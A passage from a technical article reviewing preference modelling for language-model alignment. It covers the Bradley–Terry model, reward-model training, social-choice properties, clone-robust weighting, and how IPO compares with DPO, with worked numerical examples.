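A second theorem by Pukdee and colleagues does single out the logistic. Suppose that for each prompt the preferred response is a draw from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response an independent draw from another, p₋. The chance of a triple in which y beats z is then proportional to p₊(y) · p₋(z), and the chance of one in which z beats y to p₊(z) · p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that y wins:

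[p₊(y) / p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(z) / p₋(z)]

These odds equal p₊(y) / p₋(y) divided by p₊(z) / p₋(z), so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with the score r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)). For example, suppose y makes up 30 per cent of preferred responses and 10 per cent of rejected ones, while z makes up 10 per cent of preferred responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones. The ratios are then 3 and ½, so the odds that y beats z are six to one.

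The converse is weaker. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with scores r, then some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. One can construct it by drawing losers from any distribution that covers all the responses, and winners from the same distribution reweighted by exp(r). But winners and losers need not be independent in the real data. With only two responses, for example, Bradley–Terry can match any win rate strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, even though the winner is always whichever response didn't lose.

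Pukdee and colleagues propose independence as a diagnostic and warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Passing a test of independence would support the model, but failing it would only remove the theorem's guarantee, not refute the model. This is because the theorem's converse concerns a constructed distribution and does not rule out dependence in the one that produced the data.

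A developer can also meet the condition by having one system write the preferred responses and another, independently, write the rejected ones. The learned score then measures how much more likely the first system is than the second to produce a given text. If the first system tends to write longer answers, longer answers will score higher whether or not anyone prefers them.

The logistic link also allows a trained model's output probabilities to match people's preferences. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider two responses, of which three people in five prefer the first. A model that gives the first response 60 per cent of the time matches these preferences, while one that always gives it ignores the other two people. Xiao and colleagues prove that output probabilities whose ratios match the preference odds of every pair exist only if the Bradley–Terry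 model holds, and that the probabilities are then proportional to exp(r). RLHF produces these probabilities when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, but generally not otherwise.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) make a more modest case for the logistic link in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They consider Bradley–Terry a sound way to train a reward model, but not a necessary one.

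The logistic model is used both to rank language models on leaderboards and to train reward models, which have far fewer comparisons per item. In one leaderboard's data, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each took part in over 26,000 on average. A reward model's training set usually contains each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating a separate score for each response from random comparisons would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, usually an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content.

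Sun and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns the preference probabilities as data accumulate, provided that the Bradley–Terry model is true, the reward varies smoothly with the embedding and training comes close to the best fit. Their bound on the error in the difference between two responses' scores contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is about 25 times as large when p is 99 per cent as when it is 50 per cent, so they advise comparing responses of similar quality.

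Their argument that the model is unnecessary rests on order consistency. A learned reward is order-consistent if it ranks every two responses as the true reward does. Such a reward can be any increasing transformation of the true reward, so its predicted preference probabilities can be badly wrong. But only the order matters in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

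Sun and colleagues assume that the probability of annotators picking the truly better response rises from one half as the gap between the true rewards widens. This is the general score model with an unspecified link function. Order consistency therefore does not require a logistic link, but it still assumes that each response has a single score.

*AnyRank* (2026) shows how the order can fail without that assumption. One policy, or decision-making program, scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Another scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. A judge who always prefers the higher score chooses the first policy 70 per cent of the time, although its average score is 0.70 and the second policy's is 0.85. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the first policy higher, even with infinite data. Any increasing link would do the same when only these two policies are compared, so the example counts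 against using pairwise wins to rank policies by average quality, whatever the link.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the annotations must order most pairs correctly. If the model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the annotations, and annotators are accurate enough on all but a share κ of pairs, the model orders a pair correctly with probability at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ. This bound guarantees better than chance only if the model agrees with more than 98 per cent of the annotations. That is impossible on fresh data if annotators err 5 per cent of the time, so the practical argument depends on the experiments.

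### A classifier as the alternative

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative that labels each preferred response a win and each rejected one a loss, trains a classifier to predict the label from a single response, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. Any standard classifier works, including tree-based ones, whereas Bradley–Terry training needs a model that scores both responses and takes the difference.

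With unlimited data, the classifier and Bradley–Terry rank responses in the same order if the two responses in each pair come from the same distribution. The classifier's best prediction for a response is the share of its comparisons that it wins, called its Borda score, and Bradley–Terry ranks by the same score. Any advantage of one method over the other must come from limited data or from how shared parameters generalise.

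Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments, covering six language models, two sets of Anthropic prompts (one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness), three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, four dataset sizes, three reward models and five random seeds. The reward models were a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a neural network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. An existing open-source reward model simulated the annotator and provided the reference scores for response quality. To evaluate a learned reward, Sun and colleagues used it to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then measured the reference score of the chosen response.

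The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry. With 40,000 annotations, Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose towards 38 per cent. At a fixed noise setting, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 annotations.

The simulated annotator in these runs chose the better response with a probability that was a logistic function of the quality gap. The Bradley–Terry model was therefore correct, and the runs did not test what happens when the logistic is wrong. The classifiers still performed better, which suggests that having the correct model of the judge does not decide performance at these sample sizes. This is somewhat reassuring for users of the logistic, since a small error in the link may matter less than other parts of the method, but it also removes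 one reason to insist on Bradley–Terry.

The choice of pairs also affects the quality of a reward model. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts gave substantially better reward models than the usual comparison within a prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple reward model with the same logistic loss on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four versions on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Accuracy ranged from 74.0 per cent after training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, to 82.2 per cent after training on UltraFeedback's own training data. SHP produced smaller score gaps than HH-RLHF but reached 78.4 per cent, because its comparisons constrained more of the score differences in the test. Neither group measured how much a different link function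 would have changed these figures.

The argument that only the order of rewards matters is strongest for best-of-N sampling, which picks the response with the highest reward. Standard RLHF multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so an increasing transformation of the reward can change the result even though it preserves the order. With β = 1 and three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the best response 67 per cent of the probability, while rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give it 94 per cent.

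### When the fit respects majorities

The right order can be hard to define when judges disagree. Bradley–Terry ranks responses by Borda score, so it can put another response above the one that most judges like best, or above one that beats every other response by majority vote. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, count both as serious failures. Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well despite them.

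Xiao and colleagues' answer depends on labelling budgets. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses. Every observed preference probability is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it won, and the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. A response that wins all its comparisons has more wins than any other and comes first. If the labels form a consistent order, the fit reproduces it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF satisfies both Condorcet consistency (a Condorcet winner comes first) and pairwise majority consistency (an order that agrees with every majority is the final order).

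The assumption is realistic for some pipelines. OpenAI reports that its labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. But even under this assumption, a response that wins most of its comparisons with another may not get a higher score. If the only verdicts are that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the fit gives all three the same score, even though A beats B every time they are compared.

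The main weakness of the result is that, with one label per pair, the "majority" is one person. In the invented table from the earlier voting example, response A beats each of B, C and D in 55 per cent of judgements. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair independently, A wins all three contests only 17 per cent of the time. On average A wins 1.65 contests and B, which has the highest Borda score, wins 1.95. A reward model that pools many similar prompts learns from these averages, so it will tend to return to the Borda order. The theorem guarantees that the fit is consistent with the verdicts in the dataset, which can differ from what most people prefer.

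Xiao and colleagues themselves call the property "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring more labellers. For pairs with several labels, they propose fitting Bradley–Terry to the majority verdicts. The fit ranks responses by Copeland score, which puts A first in the table. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes before fitting. Using majority votes keeps the logistic loss but discards the size of each majority, so B's 90 per cent win over D counts no more than A's 55 per cent wins.

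Majority verdicts also leave more responses undefeated, and an undefeated response has no finite best score. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) · Σ r(y)². *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that each response's observed average win rate then equals its predicted average win rate plus λ · r(y). Both terms in that sum increase with the score, so the penalised fit still ranks responses by observed win rate.

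### Near-duplicate responses

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, and language models tend to give the same answer in many wordings. Procaccia and colleagues study what happens when someone adds a near-copy of an existing response.

The case study has three descriptions of Paris, focused on romance, art and food. Of the annotators, 40 per cent rank them romance, art, food; 30 per cent rank them food, romance, art; and 30 per cent rank them art, food, romance. If annotators always follow these preferences, romance beats art in 70 per cent of comparisons, art beats food in 70 per cent, and food beats romance in 60 per cent. If every pair also appears equally often, the overall win rates are 55 per cent for romance, 50 per cent for art and 45 per cent for food.

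| | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average after adding a second food description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 70 | 40 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Art | 30 | – | 70 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Food | 60 | 30 | – | 45.0 | 46.7 |

When the three descriptions focus on romance, art and food, romance ranks first. Adding a second food description that ties with the original moves art into first place, although nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because the addition doubles the weight of comparisons with food, where art does well and romance does badly.

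The probit and linear links have the same problem as the logistic. They make the same switch because all the contests are fairly close and the links weight them almost equally. Majority verdicts do not help either. Each description beats one other at first, but with two food descriptions, art wins two majorities and romance still wins one.

Procaccia and colleagues keep the logistic link but weight the responses. They represent each response as a point in an embedding space and give it a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. They multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses. If the space is a unit square, for example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and reduces the original's to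 0.025, while the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris example, splitting food's weight equally between its two descriptions puts romance back in first place.

The reweighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a copy of a response changes the fit's scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. The standard fit lacks this guarantee. The proof assumes that each annotator's rewards change only gradually across the embedding space and that the data reflect the true win rate of every pair.

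In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and acted as the annotators. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used the three topics, and another added "restaurants" as a near-copy of food. The standard fit gave the highest average reward to romance on the first dataset and to art on the second, while the average rewards from the reweighted fit stayed roughly the same. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in generated text, but Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common it is. They note that ordinary answers to such a prompt might divide less sharply by topic.

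The remedy also requires developers to choose an embedding, a distance measure and a space of all possible responses, because the weights depend on all three. The experiment used a cube in up to 1,500 dimensions as the space. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to find duplicates but must specify when two responses are close.

### Reading scores as probabilities

A model can fit every preference probability exactly and still mislead anyone who interprets its scores as measuring something other than preference. Suppose an object lands on the left in half of trials and on the right in the other half, never in the middle. A judge sees where it landed and says which of two predictions was nearer. When the object lands on the left, "left" beats both other predictions and "middle" beats "right". When it lands on the right, all three results reverse, so every prediction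 beats every other in exactly half of their comparisons. Bradley–Terry fits these data exactly with three equal scores, but taking probabilities proportional to exp(r) gives "middle" a probability of one third, although the object never lands there.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small language model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it must not touch, and each push ends in one of 12 outcomes, nine of them hazards. The simulator runs every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gives the exact probability of each outcome. Before any comparative feedback, the model's estimate of the chance of a hazard was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on layouts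 it had not seen.

Shi and colleagues then trained the model on truthful verdicts about which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with the logarithm of the model's own probability as the score. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 runs had produced. The other training methods, including one that used the same comparisons, left at most 1.4 points there.

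More comparisons did not reduce the distortion, because it is present at the optimum of the loss. Shi and colleagues calculated before training that the optimum would put 37.9 points on outcomes that never occur, and the trained models came close to that figure. The model's most likely outcome was still right 94 to 95 per cent of the time, about as often as before, but the rest of the order was unreliable. The outcomes compared came mostly from the model's own predictions, and with this uneven design the optimum differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

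The practical effect depended on how the robot used the probabilities. When the safety threshold was chosen before the feedback, the robot wrongly rejected about 13 per cent of pushes, up from 1.7 per cent. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss but required the true outcomes that the comparisons were meant to replace. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible and counted as hazards. Excluding them left about 29 points of misplaced probability but reduced the average loss from wrong decisions to below one percentage point.

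The study covers one model, one task and one simulated judge. Its result is a reason for caution about using comparison scores as frequencies. Another link function would not fix the problem, because every link gives three equal scores in the left–right example. The method that avoided the distortion while learning from the same comparisons did so by modelling how the judge turns an outcome into a verdict. Shi and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool because it requires the judge's exact rule, which nobody has for human judges.

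## Choosing a transform for its effect on training

A developer who doubts that any score model fits the judges can instead decide directly how much to reward each preference probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ΨPO objective for this purpose. The argument for a particular preference transform Ψ depends on the policy it produces. Azar and colleagues favour the identity function because it keeps the trained policy near the reference policy even when verdicts are unanimous.

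### The policy that ΨPO produces

For a single prompt, let μ be the fixed policy that supplies the opponents, and write g(y) for the average of Ψ(P(y beats z)) over opponents z from μ. ΨPO maximises

sum over y of π(y) · g(y) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and τ is the strength of the penalty (β in the earlier formulas). The divergence is the sum of π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Dividing the objective by τ and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

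sum over y of π(y) · log[π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / π(y)]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) over all responses. Then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z

is a probability distribution, and the objective becomes log Z − KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only solution. The ratio π*(y) / π_ref(y) is proportional to exp(g(y)/τ), so it ranks the responses by their average transformed preference.

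The trained policy's probabilities can rank responses differently from the judges' preferences. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that, under Bradley–Terry, ideal training multiplies the reference odds of two responses by the preference odds raised to the power 1/τ. Suppose the reference policy gives z ten times as often as y, but 80 per cent of judges prefer y. With τ = 1, the odds of y against z rise only from 1:10 to 4:10, so the trained model still gives z more often. With τ = 0.1, y becomes overwhelmingly more likely than z.

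Trained models can fall far short of the target that the formula for π* describes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested four publicly available preference-trained models. These gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs, or 53 to 54 per cent after a correction for length. Ideal training from the same reference models would have reached a median of 93 to 99 per cent without the correction, across a range of penalty strengths. The researchers trace the low accuracy to reference models that rank many pairs wrongly and to DPO, which rarely reverses those rankings in practice.

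### Three transforms on one table

In the earlier example, A beats B in 55 per cent of judgements, A beats C in 90 per cent and B beats C in 99 per cent. The table gives scores for these responses under three transforms. Each response faces all three responses equally often, including itself. Its probability of beating itself is ½, which the step function counts as ½. The policy column assumes a uniform reference policy and τ = 1. The last row gives the Bradley–Terry likelihood fit for comparison.

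| Reward | A | B | C | Policy: A / B / C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Borda) | 0.650 | 0.647 | 0.203 | 37.9 / 37.8 / 24.3% | A |
| Step at ½ (Copeland) | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 44.8 / 32.1 / 23.0% | A |
| Logit (average log-odds) | 0.80 | 1.46 | −2.26 | 33.4 / 65.0 / 1.6% | B |
| Bradley–Terry likelihood fit | 2.853 | 2.835 | 0 | 49.0 / 48.1 / 2.8% | A |

The logit ranks B first because it converts each win rate into log-odds before averaging. B's advantage of 9 percentage points against C becomes 2.40 units of log-odds, while A's lead of 10 percentage points in their direct contest becomes only 0.40.

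The last two rows would agree if the Bradley–Terry model held, because ΨPO with the logit is then equivalent to RLHF and DPO. Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution even when the model does not hold, as long as the likelihood fit has finite scores. On this table, fully trained DPO would therefore rank A narrowly first, and only ΨPO with the logit would rank B first.

This distinction matters for an example in their paper, in which one of four responses, y4, beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time. The other three form a cycle in which y1 beats y2 99 per cent of the time. Azar and colleagues report that IPO selected y4 and DPO selected y1 at τ = 0.1, and they attribute DPO's selection to the 99 per cent win rate. The printed rates do not lead to that result, because y4 has both the higher average preference probability (0.69, against 0.50 for y1) and the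 higher average log-odds (0.82, against 0.60). Under average log-odds, y1 would have to beat y2 more than 99.6 per cent of the time to rank first, and under the likelihood fit no win rate against y2 would be enough.

### Why unanimous verdicts weaken the penalty

The logit has no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much reward as raising one from 50 to 91 per cent. At 100 per cent the reward is infinite, so if y always beats z, the optimal policy never produces z, however large the weight τ on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

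Small samples often produce win rates of 0 or 100 per cent by chance. If 80 per cent of judges prefer y to z, three judges picked at random will all choose y about half the time. With only one judge per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 100 per cent.

The same problem appears in the DPO loss. Define

h(y, z) = log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − log[π(z) / π_ref(z)]

which measures how far training has shifted the odds between y and z. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(τ · h(winner, loser)), where σ is the logistic function. For a pair with a single verdict, this loss keeps falling as h grows, so no finite shift in the odds minimises it.

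The optimal reward gap is also infinite in RLHF, but Azar and colleagues argue that this causes fewer problems in practice because developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. When the reward gap is finite, the penalty can limit how far the policy shifts. For example, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds between two responses by 20 when τ = 1 but by only 1.35 when τ = 10. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early can partly replace that regularisation. Azar and colleagues support this account by pointing to common practice and do not test it in an experiment.

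The problem may also be the estimate of the win rate. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing a preference that everyone shares with a pair that only one person has judged. A pair with one judgement needs a better estimate, for instance from more judgements. A developer could also keep the logit and smooth the data. Adding one imaginary win for each side turns a single judgement into a win rate of two-thirds, whose log-odds are only 0.69. A bounded transform makes this adjustment unnecessary, but it also limits the reward for preferences that really are unanimous.

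### Deriving the IPO loss

With the identity transform, g(y) is y's Borda score against μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. The formula for π* then requires, for every pair,

h(y, z) = [g(y) − g(z)] / τ

Estimating g(y) directly would take many judgements of each response. Azar and colleagues replace the difference g(y) − g(z) with a single verdict I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if z won, and minimise

average of (h(y, z) − I/τ)²

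This replacement looks wrong, because the average verdict on a pair is P(y beats z), which generally differs from g(y) − g(z). It works because h is a difference a(y) − a(z), where a(y) = log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], and because y and z are independent draws from μ. Once the square is expanded, the target affects the choice of policy only through its product with h. With the verdict as the target, this product averages to

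average of a(y) · g(y) − average of a(z) · (1 − g(z)) = average of a(y) · (2g(y) − 1)

The average product is the same when the target is g(y) − g(z), because g averages ½ over μ. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same minimiser.

Each recorded comparison counts twice, once with the winner listed first (I = 1) and once with the loser first (I = 0). The average of (h − 1/τ)² and h² is, up to a constant,

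(h(winner, loser) − 1/(2τ))²

The IPO loss pulls h towards a fixed target and penalises any overshoot, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows.

The IPO loss is equivalent to fitting the linear link, F(t) = ½ + t, by least squares with τ · h as the score gap. Like the logistic likelihood fit, this fit ranks responses by Borda score even when its link is wrong. So if DPO has a finite optimum and both methods reach their optima on the same well-sampled comparisons, they rank responses in the same order relative to the reference policy, but with gaps of different sizes.

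Methods that work with preference probabilities can also add a second criterion without assuming that either criterion follows Bradley–Terry. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends IPO to maximise the probability that judges prefer a response while limiting the probability that they consider it worse on the second criterion, such as harmfulness.

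### Tests on a few options

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with problems that have no prompt and only a few possible responses. In the simplest, y always beats z and the reference policy is uniform. Each response's opponent is equally likely to be y or z, so the average preference probability is ¾ for y and ¼ for z. The IPO policy then chooses y with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 51 per cent at τ = 10, 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 99 per cent at τ = 0.1. DPO converges to choosing y 100 per cent of the time at all three values of τ.

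"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" reports experiments that trained small policies on recorded judgements for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. In one dataset, response *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*, once each. DPO put all the probability on *a* at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference under a strong penalty. Under the IPO formula, response *a* gets 45 per cent of the probability when the penalty strength τ is 1 and 96 per cent when τ is 0.1.

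Azar and colleagues also tested a response, c, that had never won. They report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO reduced it gradually as the penalty weakened. They expect such responses to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once. However, the printed dataset contains one win for a over b, one for b over a and no comparison involving c. Neither loss function would change c's score on those data, so the reported result presumably comes from a dataset in which c lost.

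A bounded target does not control the probability of responses that are missing from the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, where the first two are compared twice with opposite results. The DPO loss is lowest whenever those two have equal probability, even if almost all the probability goes to the third, which nobody judged. The IPO loss has the same weakness because it too depends only on probability ratios between compared responses. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but their proof assumes that the sampled responses cover everything the policy can produce, which is unrealistic for a language model. In a toy sequence problem with one recorded preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial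 probability onto sequences absent from the data.

### Near-certain preferences and unseen pairs

Near-certain preferences also make a score model's predictions for other pairs unstable. Suppose x beats y with probability p and y beats z with probability q. Any score model must then predict that x beats z with probability

F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q))

The prediction F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)) changes with p at the rate F′(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)) / F′(F⁻¹(p)). When p is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero. If q is close enough to 0 that the score gaps F⁻¹(p) and F⁻¹(q) nearly cancel, the numerator stays large. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) use this argument in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* to prove that the rate has no upper bound for any smooth link that increases over the whole number line.

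In their example, p = 0.99 and q = 0.02. If one trained model learns p as 0.9999 and another as 0.9801, the logistic link predicts that x beats z in 99.5 per cent of judgements under the first model and 50 per cent under the second. (The paper gives the first figure as about 96 per cent, but its formula yields 99.5.) The probit predicts 95 and 50 per cent. The linear link, which the theorem does not cover, predicts 52 and 50 per cent. This smaller gap counts in favour of IPO, which fits a linear link, although Xu and Kankanhalli did not test it.

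One experiment used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99 per cent of the training examples, the second beat the third at a rate that varied between runs, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 100 per cent after fairly small changes in the data. Some of the large swings occurred where the theory does not predict them. The paper tentatively attributes these to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation. The experiment shows that trained models can be unstable, but it only partly supports the proposed explanation.

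Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences faithfully and making robust predictions about unseen pairs. They suggest that faithfulness may matter more for a model meant only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and robustness more for a general-purpose model. They also prove that models for rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive than the pairwise Bradley–Terry model.

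### Stretching the reward instead

The identity transform compresses strong preferences. A method for training robots does the opposite, and its terminology can make it look like a change of link. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build ranked lists of robot movements from pairwise judgements and then fit a reward with what they call a "linear score function". The usual model sets the probability that movement 1 beats movement 2 to

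exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

They use R₁ / (R₁ + R₂) instead, with positive rewards R. Setting R = exp(r) makes the two formulas identical, so the preference probabilities are still Bradley–Terry. R is the playing strength in Zermelo's version of the model. The link is still the logistic, applied to differences in log R, and is unrelated to the linear link.

The change affects training because the robot learns from R instead of r. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which widens the gaps between high rewards. With 500 judgements and no ranked lists, learning from R raised the average success rate from 51 to 70 per cent on a lever-pulling task, but only from 10 to 11 per cent on a box-closing task. With ranked lists, the rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent for the lever and from 23 to 52 per cent for the box.

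These results suggest that the scale of the reward can matter a great deal even when two rewards imply the same preference probabilities. The comparison is imperfect because Choi and colleagues sum rewards over the steps of a movement and limit the size of each step's reward differently in the two versions. The tasks involved robot control, so the effect on language models may differ.

### How sampling changes IPO's optimum

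IPO's reward is an average over opponents, so it depends on how they are sampled. In the example with A, B and C, A's lead over B in average preference probability is 0.05 times the share of opponents that are A or B, minus 0.09 times the share that are C. With the same judges' preferences, A therefore ranks first if C makes up less than about 36 per cent of the sample, and B ranks first if C makes up more.

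Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that for any sampling distribution fixed in advance, some table of preferences has a Condorcet winner that IPO does not put first, and some table has a Smith set that IPO does not rank entirely above the other responses. If the distribution can depend on the preferences, however, there is always one with which IPO puts the Condorcet winner first, and one with which it ranks the whole Smith set above the rest.

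In the earlier voting table, for example, A beats each of B, C and D by 55 to 45, but B has the highest Borda score because it beats D by 90 to 10. If A makes up more than 70 per cent of the opponents and the other three share the remainder equally, IPO ranks A first, because most opponents are then copies of A, against which A scores 50 per cent and B scores 45. Chen, He and colleagues argue that such sampling is plausible because good models already produce the better responses more often. But choosing the distribution deliberately would require estimating the preferences first, and they leave that problem open.

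Even a well-chosen sampling distribution cannot always reproduce a consistent majority order in full. Chen, He and colleagues give a table with a consistent majority order that IPO fails to follow under any sampling that includes every response. This problem does not arise under strong stochastic transitivity, because the winner of a direct contest then does at least as well as the loser against every opponent, and therefore on average however the opponents are weighted.

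Sampling still affects the gaps between responses' average win rates. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds and three responses have scores of 2, 1 and −3. The first two have nearly the same win rate against the third, 99.3 and 98.2 per cent, but their win rates differ by 23 percentage points when the opponent is either of the top two. If the weak response makes up half the opponents, a policy trained using IPO with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference produces the best response 3.4 times as often as the second. The ratio rises to 8.1 if the weak response makes up a tenth of the opponents. A sampler that produces fewer weak responses can therefore make the trained policy less varied, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

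### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, using the latest model to generate new responses and sometimes as the reference policy. Chen, He and colleagues describe this with two settings. The first, λ, is the share of opponents that come from the latest model. The second, α, measures how closely the reference policy follows that model, from 0 when the reference is fixed to 1 when it is always the latest model.

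If preferences form a cycle, training may never settle. Suppose three responses beat each other in a circle, each with probability ½ + a, and the original reference and sampling policies are uniform. The uniform policy is then unstable, and training oscillates around it, if

α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1

This happens when τ is below about 0.115 if the reference is fixed, opponents come only from the latest model and majorities are 70 per cent (a = 0.2). A stronger penalty, a more stable reference and more opponents from a fixed source all help prevent it. Chen, He and colleagues prove that training converges for any preferences if these safeguards are strong enough.

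The policy may lose variety in its responses when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and neighbouring responses in the ranking differ clearly. If the reference is always the latest model, the probability of the top response converges to 1. A partly fixed reference prevents this, but the probability can still come close to 1 when the penalty is weak.

To test these predictions, Chen, He and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in ratings into a preference probability. They then applied the IPO formula 3,000 times to each of 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Weaker penalties and references that followed the latest model more closely led to larger oscillations on the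 cyclic tables and less varied policies on the others. The tables came from real ratings, but no language models were trained. Picking qualities at random can itself create cycles, so the counts do not show how often people's preferences are cyclic. They also found similar oscillation and collapse in their analysis of DPO.

### What IPO gives up, and how it compares with DPO

IPO assigns every verdict the same target, 1/(2τ), however strong the underlying preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a uniform target amplifies the signal from pairs of similar quality and dampens it for pairs with a clear winner, and proposes varying the target instead.

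The objection applies most directly when each pair has a single verdict. When a pair has many verdicts, opposing ones partly cancel, so for a pair considered alone, a 99 per cent preference produces a shift 9.8 times as large as a 55 per cent preference does, compared with 22.9 times under the logit.

The bound also limits how much IPO can lower the probability of a bad response. Average preference probabilities differ by at most 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). At τ = 1 this factor is about 2.7, so a harmful response that the reference policy often produced would remain fairly common. A smaller τ permits a larger change, but for every pair, including those on which judges barely agree.

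Experiments on language models give some support to the claim that IPO stays closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. IPO was less prone to this decline and generally stayed closer to the reference at the same nominal penalty. The largest IPO model showed little or no decline. However, the same nominal penalty may not constrain the policy equally under different losses, so part of the difference may come from how the penalty is scaled.

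The advantage largely disappears when researchers tune each method separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, trying at least six penalty strengths and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, IPO won 91.4 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 91.2 per cent, a negligible difference with 500 test examples. With the model Mistral 7B, IPO came first on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, but it held no such lead across models and tests. *ConfPO* (2025) likewise reports that IPO and several other variants show no consistent advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following.

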